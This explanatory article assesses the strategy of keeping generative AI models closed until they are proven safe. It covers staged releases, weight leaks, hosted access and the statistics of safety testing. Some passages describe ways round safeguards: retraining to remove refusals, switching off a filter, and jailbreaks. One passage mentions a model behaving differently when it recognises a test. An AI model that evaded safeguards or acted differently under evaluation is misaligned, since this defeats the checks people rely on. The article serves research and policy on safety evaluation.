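# Developing Generative AI in Private Until It Is Safe: How the Strategy Works and the Case That It Is Impractical

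## What it means to keep a model closed until it is safe

Closed development is a safety strategy in which a company builds a generative AI model, tests it in private with the help of a few chosen outsiders, and opens it to the public only after judging it safe. Drug and aircraft makers work in roughly this way, and since chatbots reached a mass audience in late 2022, some researchers and advocacy groups have asked AI companies to do the same. Critics reply that the strategy won't work because generative models are too unlike drugs and the market for them is too crowded. Who is right depends on facts about testing, security and competition.

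### From training to open weights

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images, code or actions in response to open-ended requests. Developers make one by training a neural network, a mathematical system with billions of adjustable numbers, on an enormous amount of data. A language model learns mostly by predicting what comes next in a stretch of text, and training adjusts its numbers until the predictions are good. In further rounds of training, people rate the model's answers to shape how it responds. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, points out that developers typically cannot know everything that data sets of this size contain.

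A model's weights are the numbers that remain when training ends. For practical purposes they are the model, because anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run it or train it further. Someone with a copy can also get around some of the safeguards that limit misuse, which include trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Further training can wear away the refusals, which are stored in the weights, and monitoring and bans don't apply to a stolen or published copy because they run on the developer's servers.

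A new model usually starts in internal deployment, where the developer's own staff use it, often well before any release. A limited release to selected outside organizations may follow. The next stage is hosted access, where people use the model through the developer's servers and the developer can monitor what they do, change the model or cut them off. Some developers then publish the weights, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone may download, run and alter.

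*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a finer scale with six levels, based on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What people outside the developer get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; in the extreme case, no knowledge that the model exists | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time, with intervals for monitoring and research | GPT-2 |
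| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud-based or API | A programming connection to those servers, sometimes with the option of further training | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component, such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Everything, including data and code | GPT-J, BLOOM |

For safety purposes, the hosted and API levels can be grouped as hosted access. The sharpest break in the table comes just below them, where the weights become downloadable. A developer that finds a fault in a hosted model can repair or withdraw it, but once people have downloaded a model, the developer can only ask them to update or delete their copies. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists the inability to decommission a model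 whose weights are public as a risk in its own right.

Developers can decide who may use a model separately from how those people access it. They can limit any level of access short of full openness to approved users, but the limit is easier to enforce when the model stays on a server, because the developer can revoke an account. When the model is downloaded, as Solaiman noted, an approved researcher can send the file to another researcher.

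The scale measures only what outsiders can do, so a fully closed model may be unused, or the company's engineers may be using it all day.

### Closed development and staged release

Unlike the other entries in the table, "staged" describes a movement from one level of access to another. People also use the word loosely for two different strategies: closed development, in which developers release nothing until the model is safe, and staged release, in which they widen access in steps and pause to study the effects. OpenAI used staged release in 2019, when it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.

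Gipiškis and colleagues described two forms of staged release. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first offer the model through its own servers, look for dangerous abilities, perhaps train it further, and publish the weights only if confident that little large-scale risk remains. Alternatively, the developer can keep the weights private and give a small group of users access before a larger one. In both cases, a fault that appears while few people have access should do less damage than the same fault in a widely used model.

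Closed development and staged release differ in where the evidence of safety comes from. In closed development, the developer must gather it before the public is exposed to the model. With staged release, the developer accepts some exposure because use by outsiders supplies part of the evidence. Developers accept much more exposure with iterative deployment, in which they release successive models early and correct the faults that users run into.

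In practice the strategies overlap. A company can keep a model closed for months and then release it in stages. A limited release can belong to either strategy, depending on what the selected organizations do with the model. If they test it, and wider release depends on what they find, they are extra testers in a closed process. If they use it for their own work while the developer monitors how they use it, the first stage of release has begun.

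### The proposal in its defenders' words

*Safeguarding AI* (Barrett and Hendrix, 2023), published by New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights seven months after ChatGPT appeared, makes one of the plainest cases for waiting. It recommends that companies test generative systems "primarily in the lab" and release them only once they are "proven safe and effective for their intended use." It also recommends that companies keep monitoring models after release, as a supplement to in-house testing and not a replacement for it, and be ready to withdraw any that turn out to be dangerous.

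Barrett and Hendrix objected to testing "in the wild," on ordinary users. In February 2023, Microsoft had launched a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that insisted on the wrong year to early users and, in one case, urged a newspaper columnist to leave his wife. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended the general approach by saying that nobody can build the perfect product in a lab. Barrett and Hendrix answered that manufacturers do not test new airplane designs with passengers on board.

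In the recommendation, "primarily" allows for some learning after release but "proven" allows for very little, and Barrett and Hendrix named no test or threshold that would count as proof. Elsewhere in the report they went further, arguing that companies should not release risky systems whose behavior they cannot explain. On the evidence they quoted, that would have ruled out every large model of the day. They also objected to corporate secrecy, which keeping a model closed tends to deepen, and proposed that companies disclose their data sources and tests while keeping the core code private.

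Barrett and Hendrix addressed this advice to companies, which could follow it without waiting for Congress. At least one company, Safe Superintelligence Inc., has since made a version of it a business plan. It was founded in 2024 and intended to sell nothing until it had built a safe AI far more capable than people. Others want a legal requirement. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, called for an approval system modeled on the FDA's (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). He argued that a drug maker has to convince the regulator first, at a cost of about a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least that much (凤凰网, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026, in Chinese). Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed in December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems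 it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright.

### The comparison with drug trials

Nearly every version of the proposal uses the drug comparison. FDA's *Step 3*, the agency's public guide to clinical research, describes how drug trials work. After testing a drug in animals, a developer applies to test it in people, and FDA has 30 days to review the application. Phase 1 tests the drug in 20 to 100 people over several months to find out how much of it the body tolerates. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, lasts up to two years, and looks at side effects and early signs of benefit. Phase 3 enrolls 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years and provides most of the safety data, because smaller studies can miss less common side effects. Phase 4 follows several thousand more people after approval.

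By the FDA's figures, about 70 percent of drugs get through phase 1 trials, 33 percent through phase 2 and 25 to 30 percent through phase 3. Multiplied together, those rates mean that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. An AI developer that adopts this system will likely never release its product.

The manufacturer bears the burden of proof throughout. The best example of the system working is FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide, which AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) recounts. Other countries had already allowed the drug, a treatment for morning sickness, onto the market, and it caused life-threatening birth defects.

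Drug trials fit awkwardly with the slogan of testing in the lab because they do not take place in a laboratory. The FDA states that preclinical research is no substitute for studying how a drug interacts with the human body, and the trial phases expose increasingly large groups of volunteers to a product whose safety is still in doubt. That looks more like a supervised staged release than closed development. The comparison supports requiring safety tests before general sale, but it gives much less support to the idea that private testing alone is enough.

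Drug trials are workable because their designers can decide so much in advance. The protocol specifies who takes part, what dose they get and which assessments follow. FDA staff and the manufacturer agree on end points, the measurements used to judge whether the drug worked. Sometimes they use a quicker measurement, such as a shrinking tumor, in place of a slower one, such as remission. The drug is the same for every patient, and the manufacturer can recall it if problems appear later.

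A general-purpose model, one that can perform a broad range of distinct tasks, has no defined use in this sense. The AI Now Institute concluded that FDA-style review suits finished applications best and underlying models worst, because nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a model. A model also has no defined dose, since the same weights may write one sentence for a student or run for days as an agent with tools and passwords, with very different risks.

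Testers can measure some harms, for example by checking whether a model writes working malicious code. But the eight risks that worried Barrett and Hendrix included the decline of the news business, which no laboratory test could reveal because the damage would come from millions of readers no longer clicking through to news sites.

The AI Now Institute also contrasted drugs, which are fixed, with AI systems, which vary. This slightly overstates the difference, since a given set of weights is as fixed as a tablet. However, the output can differ for the same input, and developers often update the system around the weights. Developers can still recall a hosted model, but not one released with open weights.

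FDA has faced these difficulties in an easier case, medical devices that contain generative AI. MedTech Dive reported that by September 2026 the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with some AI component, but none that used generative AI. This is partly because many companies are waiting for FDA to settle its rules. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the agency acknowledged that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for robust monitoring afterward. It also proposed to judge the finished device, not the general model inside it. The agency raised the possibility of assessing such devices somewhat as medical boards assess physicians, by examination and supervised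 practice, as described in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, but none of these ideas is policy yet.

Defenders of premarket approval reasonably reply that the lack of good tests for general-purpose models is a reason to require them. AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's observation that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

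### What the strategy needs

Keeping a model closed until it is safe protects the public only if several things hold.

1. Tests detect the harms that matter, including harms that are rare or that appear only when a particular kind of user makes a particular kind of request.
2. Behavior in tests predicts behavior in use. A model that does well under examination has to do as well among strangers, some of whom mean harm.
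3. The model stays contained and does no harm while it is closed. Containment can fail quickly: the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access, by Solaiman's account. And a model that never leaves the building may still have hundreds of users inside it.
4. Nobody else releases an equivalent. As Gipiškis and colleagues observed, if a single developer puts out an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious users can turn to that one.
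5. The developer can afford to wait. Drug trials take years, while training a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of ability yet reached, typically takes several months. *Certified Safe* (2024), a design for approval regulation of such models, treats the shorter schedule as a chance to reduce the regulatory burden. It is also a measure of how much can change in the field during a long review.

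These conditions can fail separately, with different results. If tests miss harms, or if good behavior in tests does not carry over to public use, waiting cannot establish that a model is safe, though it may still reveal faults worth fixing. If the weights leak or a competitor releases an equally capable model, the public faces the danger whatever the tests found, though perhaps some months later. If waiting costs more than a company can bear, the company will stop waiting. The following sections describe the first attempts to hold models back, then examine each condition.

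## The first staged releases, from GPT-2 to hosted access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues any passage of text. The company had trained four versions but at first published only the smallest. According to OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), it feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. (Irene Solaiman, the lead author, later drew up the six-level scale of access described above.) Larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI released them in order of size over nine months and studied the risks between releases.

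| 2019 | Version released, by number of parameters (adjustable numbers) | What OpenAI published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on risks, a template for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

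Every version was downloadable, so OpenAI's only remaining choice after each stage was whether to publish the next one.

### How OpenAI decided to continue

Four outside groups studied the model between releases. Cornell University looked at whether people believe machine-written news, and the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism studied how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon studied bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical tests can still recognize the model's text after someone has trained the model further.

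Under these agreements, a partner could use the model only for research that OpenAI had approved, could not pass it on, and had to report every four weeks. The partner had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, though OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Negotiating the agreements took a lot of work, and Solaiman and colleagues saw no standard form that would suit every case. They also saw a trade-off in adding partners, since each one makes a leak more likely.

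OpenAI did not set a score that a model had to reach before the next stage. In August, it said it planned to release the largest version within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. OpenAI would therefore release the model unless evidence of harm turned up, whereas a drug maker has to provide evidence of safety before it can sell a drug.

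### What the research found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, the Cornell partners, showed people news stories that GPT-2 had generated from the opening of a real *New York Times* article. In one group, 72 percent judged the machine-written stories credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the paper. A person had picked the better samples, as a propagandist might. In a follow-up study, Kreps and McCain replaced that person with an automatic filter and scored credibility out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. Some readers noticed factual errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

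OpenAI said that the small gap between the two largest versions made it more inclined to release the larger one. This reasoning has some merit, but the comparison was with a model that OpenAI itself had published three months earlier. If a developer judges each model against its own previous release, a series of small steps can add up to a large change.

The results on detection were less reassuring. In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. Its best detector in November reached about 95 percent, on a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts. If 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written and the detector is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds, it will catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also flag 495 human ones. More than four in five of the posts it flags will then be human-written.

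Further training made GPT-2's text harder to detect. The Middlebury group trained the model on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the resulting models produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. An existing detector missed most of this text. However, it almost never mislabeled human writing, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred could justify suspicion of a whole account. OpenAI concluded that platforms would have to combine detectors with human judgment and metadata, such as how quickly an account posts. It then released the largest version of GPT-2 without having solved the detection problem.

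The company also watched public forums where people had a history of spreading disinformation. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who understood little about machine learning, and the talk had died down by May. It found no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. Solaiman and colleagues interpreted these findings cautiously because they could not see what criminal groups or states did in private, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

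The apparent lack of misuse is hard to interpret. Staging may have kept the better versions away from people who would have abused them, or GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth abusing. The second explanation seems more likely for ordinary spammers, since getting convincing messages out of the model still took close human supervision.

Holding back the largest version of GPT-2 made no difference for some faults, such as bias. OpenAI reviewed at least 100 outputs per prompt and found, for example, that GPT-2 tended to portray criminals as men. The two largest versions did not differ significantly in gender, racial or religious bias, so anyone who had downloaded the smaller of the two, released in August, already had a model with these biases.

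### Replication and criticism

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a language model more than five times as large. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, made his own copy and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI acknowledged that models larger than GPT-2 were already public by November. It went ahead with the last stage mainly to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

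The Brown group argued that withholding a model protects little when students can rebuild it. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, argued instead that researchers should release large models because defenders need them. They had built Grover, a system that both writes fake news and detects it, and its largest version recognized text from Grover models with 92 percent accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release helps defenders, but answered that it also helps attackers and that the defenses have gaps. In their own experiments, a detector built on RoBERTa, which cannot write text of this kind, outperformed one of equal capacity built on GPT-2, so defenders did not necessarily need the generator.

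*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) later criticized model size as a very imprecise way to control use, since withholding larger models holds back good uses along with bad ones. The smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at writing propaganda because they were worse at writing in general.

OpenAI's own assessment of staged release was modest. Solaiman and colleagues thought it mainly affected people with low or middling skills. They wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy once the company had described GPT-2 and released a small version, because motivated people could replicate the rest. They had also found it hard to weigh harms against benefits before publication. It was hard even to learn how far other laboratories had got, and before the announcement OpenAI did not know whether or how soon anyone else would publish a similar system.

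Still, the example influenced others. Zellers and colleagues released Grover in steps, the software company Hugging Face kept some of its models private, and the startup AI21 Labs released only a version about as large as the GPT-2 models then public. OpenAI's delay lasted as long as it did partly because several people who could have ended it chose not to. Such restraint is harder to count on when more developers and more money are involved.

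### Two leaks

OpenAI kept GPT-2's larger versions private until it chose to release them. Two later developers planned to release their models to a limited group first, but lost control of distribution within days.

Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, came out in August 2022. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* described a "first stage" in which approved researchers could get the weights, with a public release to follow soon. More than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day. The model needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, so anyone with a copy of the weights and a good home computer could run it.

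A copy of Stable Diffusion leaked before the public release. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to August 17 and records that users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, reportedly used the leaked model to make fake pornographic images of celebrities. Stability AI had included a filter for offensive images, but ActuIA reported that users could switch it off.

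The leak barely changed Stability AI's schedule, because the company was about to publish the weights anyway. A few more days probably would not have prevented the fake images, since the official version had the same optional filter. The case is better evidence that limited access to weights is hard to maintain than that a longer first stage would have helped.

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. On March 3, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a download link on 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Copies spread from there, and one person used Meta's own code page to ask the company to add the link.

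In June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They called the leak regrettable but predictable, and complained that Meta had published little about the risks and done little to stop the model from helping with crime. ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, but LLaMA complied. The senators also asked whether Meta had considered keeping the model on its own servers and letting researchers use it there.

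Blumenthal and Hawley accepted two arguments for openness, that outside researchers can find and fix more flaws with a full copy of a model and that closed models could entrench the largest companies. VentureBeat reported that some supporters of open-source AI nevertheless saw their letter as a threat, and Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science.

*Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that the leak let people with bad intentions use the model freely, while careful researchers still felt bound by Meta's rules. A Stanford team had built an improved version called Alpaca and was withholding its weights while it talked to Meta. The commentary was right about the leak, because once one recipient breaks the rules, the restriction mostly binds the people who still follow them. It also concluded that openness does more good than restricted release.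 It based this on the record of earlier open models, which had so far brought much more benefit than harm, but that record is weak evidence about more capable models.

### Why developers moved to hosted access

OpenAI had already changed its release method by then. In 2020 it offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only through its own servers. Its motive was partly commercial, but it also worried about misuse such as mass-produced disinformation. Shevlane named this approach "structured access" and developed a theory of it.

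The theory starts from the fact that a model's weights are both information, which people can copy and alter, and a tool. A developer that publishes the weights gives away both. Publishing only part of a model doesn't work well either. In 2019 researchers at Microsoft released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. The model was useless without that code but worked fully for anyone who found a substitute online, so no partial release could have allowed only the harmless uses.

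Hosting a model on a server lets people use it without having the file. Besides monitoring users and cutting them off, the developer can decide who gets an account and for what purpose, limit how many requests each person makes, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. At first, OpenAI generally allowed some uses of GPT-3, such as picking out keywords, and banned others, such as spam. It judged others individually, such as writing social media posts. Unlike with GPT-2, it could change these rules whenever it learned something new.

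Shevlane paired these controls on use with controls on modification and copying, because limits on use do little if users can remove them by retraining the model. Keeping a model on a server does not fully prevent copying, since a customer can collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them. Limiting the number of requests makes this harder.

Hosting also has drawbacks. Outside researchers cannot take the model apart or adapt it as they like, and a small university laboratory may not be able to afford the servers to host its own models. Shevlane suggested partial remedies. A developer could let customers retrain a model on its servers after checking what they want to do, or run a researcher's analysis tools on the model and send back the results. A shared, independent service could host models for groups that cannot do it themselves. Each remedy requires the developer, or whoever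 runs the service, to agree to the request.

The most common objection to hosting is that it concentrates power in a few companies. Shevlane replied that handing out copies spreads the freedom to use a technology but gives nobody a say in the rules for its use. Wide availability also doesn't always help the weak most, since an employee cannot simply put the boss under AI surveillance. These are good arguments against the idea that open weights automatically make society more equal, but they do not show that companies will use their control well. Shevlane's answer to that worry was outside regulation, most of which did not yet exist.

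After GPT-2, developers increasingly closed their language models or limited access to them. In Solaiman's survey of releases up to 2022, models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while more powerful models, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed. Caution may explain part of this pattern, but companies also had a commercial interest in protecting their products.

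Hosting did not end misuse. Blumenthal and Hawley noted in their letter that people had used ChatGPT for malware, phishing and fraud. But hosting lets the developer respond to misuse, which makes a mistaken release less harmful and weakens the case for proving a model safe in advance. This argument is weakest for the most severe risks, because a response cannot undo harm that has already happened.

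### What staging can add

When a developer stages a hosted release, it usually widens access without changing the model. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed experts about this kind of staged release and 26 other safety measures. The survey went to 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 76 completed it.

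Participants rated on a five-point scale whether each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety including weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias. They could also call a measure technically infeasible, and they chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. They were to assume throughout that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well, and a competent regulator oversaw it.

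In written comments, several experts said that staged deployment lets a developer see real effects on a small scale, catch risks that nobody foresaw and adjust its safeguards before full release. They pointed out that other industries and ordinary software developers already work this way. Others were less convinced:

- Some harms appear only with very large numbers of users or more varied ones, so a small first stage will miss them.
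- People planning serious misuse can behave well, or stay away, until everyone has access.
- Staging does not apply to open models, and helps less if the developer intends to publish the weights eventually.

The second point is a serious problem for a developer that treats a quiet first stage as evidence of safety. OpenAI could not have told from its forum monitoring in 2019 whether people lacked interest or were waiting. The third point needs qualifying because Uuk and colleagues defined the measure to include a hosted stage before any release of weights, and that stage can still reveal faults in time to fix them. Experts also worried that early access would favor a privileged few and that an uneventful first stage would give false assurance.

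The study's list of eight priority measures included testing before release but not staged deployment. Depending on the kind of risk, 70 to 86 percent of participants agreed that risk assessments before deployment would be effective, and 62 to 87 percent said the same of independent audits. This gives some support to those who want more work done before a model is released to the public, although the experts also warned that such tests cannot predict every danger and that companies may judge their own products too leniently.

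The survey records opinion, and its assumptions make every measure on the list look better. Only 7.9 percent of participants worked in industry, where people know most about putting such measures into practice. Another 29 people started the long questionnaire but did not finish it. The comments are useful as a list of considerations, but they do not show how many experts held each view.

How much staging adds to a hosted release depends largely on how well the developer does everything else. A limited first stage adds little if the developer's tests bring out a model's dangerous abilities, the developer leaves a margin for error, its safeguards resist jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around them) and it reliably spots misuse. Staging also adds little if the new model is only slightly more capable than ones already public. It matters most when a model goes well beyond what people already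 have and the developer has reason to doubt its own tests or safeguards. The developer can then hold back the riskiest features at first, such as further training by customers or software that lets the model act on its own for long periods, or offer them only to users it trusts or can watch closely.

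## How many tests it takes to rule out a rare harm

A developer that keeps a model closed has to judge from a limited number of tests how the model will behave in an enormous number of conversations. The developer can look for the cause of any harmful output the tests turn up, but if they turn up none, it still has to estimate how common such outputs could be. Statisticians have a simple formula for this, the rule of three.

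### The rule of three

Suppose a model produces a harmful output in a fraction p of conversations, so that each test has a probability of 1 − p of being harmless. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the probability that all n of them are harmless is (1 − p)^n. To find an upper limit on p, look for the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

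(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for small medical trials. After 300 clean tests, a tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the harm rate is below about 1 percent, but not that it is zero.

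*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug makers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. A phase 3 trial with 3,000 patients, the top of the FDA's usual range, can rule out only side effects that affect more than about one patient in a thousand.

To rule out a harm rate above one in a million conversations, a developer needs about three million tests with no harmful result. At that rate, a service with a billion conversations a day would produce about a thousand harmful ones daily. A service of that size is realistic. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, although one conversation can contain many messages. At that pace, users send three million messages in under two minutes.

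To show that the same service would average no more than one harmful conversation a day, the developer would need to run about three billion tests, all without a harmful output. A single harmful output raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developer then retrains the model to remove the fault, the earlier tests were run on a model it no longer plans to release.

### The same arithmetic for self-driving cars

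Makers of self-driving cars faced this problem earlier. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, American traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

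Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers is harder. If they really were 20 percent safer, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it. More common harms are much easier to test. Reported injuries occurred at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, and the same fleet could show that it met that benchmark by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take two months.

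Kalra and Paddock concluded that it may be impossible to establish the safety of self-driving cars before the public uses them, even with simulations and other methods. They recommended pilot studies, and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in.

Ten years later, one company has nearly reached the RAND figure. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is strong evidence about serious crashes, but it does not establish the death rate alone, because the category combines deaths with injuries. Waymo collected this evidence by running a public taxi service, so nobody could have used it to decide whether to open the service.

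Waymo based that decision on more than mileage. It uses a safety case, a structured argument that draws on the system's design, simulations and tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) develops a way to combine such evidence with road testing. A researcher who worked on it defended the approach in a December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, arguing that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. The researcher also conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

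The reply is fair, and it applies to AI models too, since a developer rarely starts out knowing nothing about a model. But a language model's behavior comes from training, and engineers cannot check it part by part as they can check a car's brakes, so the developer has less prior evidence to add to the test results.

### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

The rule of three gives a limit on the harm rate but doesn't measure how much more confident a clean result should make us. To measure this, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the hypothesis that the model has an unacceptable harm rate, p, with the hypothesis that it has a lower, acceptable rate, rp. Kaur usually sets r at 0.5, so the acceptable model causes harm half as often.

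The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of seeing it from the worse model divided by the probability of seeing it from the better one:

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

The odds after the test that the model is the worse one are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is close to 1, the test was almost useless because the odds barely changed.

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model passes all of them, and its failure rate is either 1 percent or 0.5 percent. The ratio of the probability of that result at the higher rate to its probability at the lower rate is (0.99/0.995)^520, or about 0.07. Someone who began with even odds should now put the chance that the model has the higher rate at about 7 percent. If the two rates are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person should still put the chance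 at about 44 percent, because a model with either rate would probably have passed.

Turning the formula around gives the number of clean tests needed to multiply the odds by a chosen factor, τ:

n ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

The table gives Kaur's results for r = 0.5, with the number of tests that the rule of three requires in the last column.

| Unacceptable harm rate | Clean tests to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold | For 95 percent confidence that the rate is lower |
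|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 | 299,572 |

The right column depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. A regulator who thinks it is 100 times worse, and who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, needs to cut those odds a hundredfold. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for a hundredfold cut only in the first row.

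The formula also gives the lowest harm rate for which a clean result is useful on a fixed budget. If at most 100,000 tests can be run and a clean result only has to halve the odds, that rate is 0.693 / (100,000 × 0.5), or about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, 100,000 clean tests can't halve the odds. If a clean result has to cut the odds tenfold, the lowest rate rises to 4.6 in 100,000.

Kaur assumes a budget of 100,000 tests, but a large developer with automated grading can exceed it. A million tests would lower the first boundary to a harm rate of 1.4 in a million, and each further tenfold reduction would take ten times as many tests.

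To rebut the idea that safety benchmarks are worthless, Kaur also pointed out that at a harm rate of 1 percent, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with exactly one harmful output. This is less striking than it sounds, because both results point toward the better model. The worse model would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and the better one two or three. At a harm rate of 0.1 percent, a single harmful output counts against the model and carries 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean run.

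### What the calculation assumes

Kaur's results depend on the tests being roughly independent. But people often write test prompts by varying a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. If prompts come in groups of 25 and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 150 independent ones.

The results also assume a fixed rule for scoring outputs, because p is the rate at which the model produces outputs that the grader counts as harmful. A stricter grader that flags borderline answers will find a higher rate, which may be high enough to measure with a practical number of tests. If a grader misses half of all harmful outputs, the true harm rate could be up to twice the limit calculated from a run with no flagged outputs.

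The measured rate of harm also depends on whether testers count prompts or responses. Anthropic reported in 2023 that four of 328 test prompts had led its model Claude 2 to give a response worse than a standard refusal. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, so, as Kaur pointed out, readers could not work out the share of responses that were harmful, which is what matters to users.

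All of these calculations also assume that the test prompts resemble real use and that the model does not behave differently because it recognizes a test.

### Searching for failures

Random testing is inefficient when testers know what they are looking for. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave and change their approach as they learn what works. Kaur's formula also covers red-teaming if the harm rates are replaced by the probabilities that a whole red-teaming campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and against a safe one.

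Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of safe ones. One failed campaign would then cut the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold, from even to 1 to 9. At a harm rate of 0.1 percent, testing with a fixed set of prompts would require about 4,400 clean results for the same reduction. Three independent failed campaigns would cut the odds by a factor of more than 700.

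A campaign's success rate against safe models matters too. If it would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of safe ones, even five failures would reduce the odds that a model is unsafe by less than a single failure of the better campaign. An expert who sends a hundred related prompts has run one campaign, not a hundred. To repeat the trial, someone else has to start from the beginning.

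These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. To measure how often a campaign catches unsafe models, a developer has to try it on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Measuring how often the campaign succeeds against safe models is even harder, because the tester first needs to know that a model is safe.

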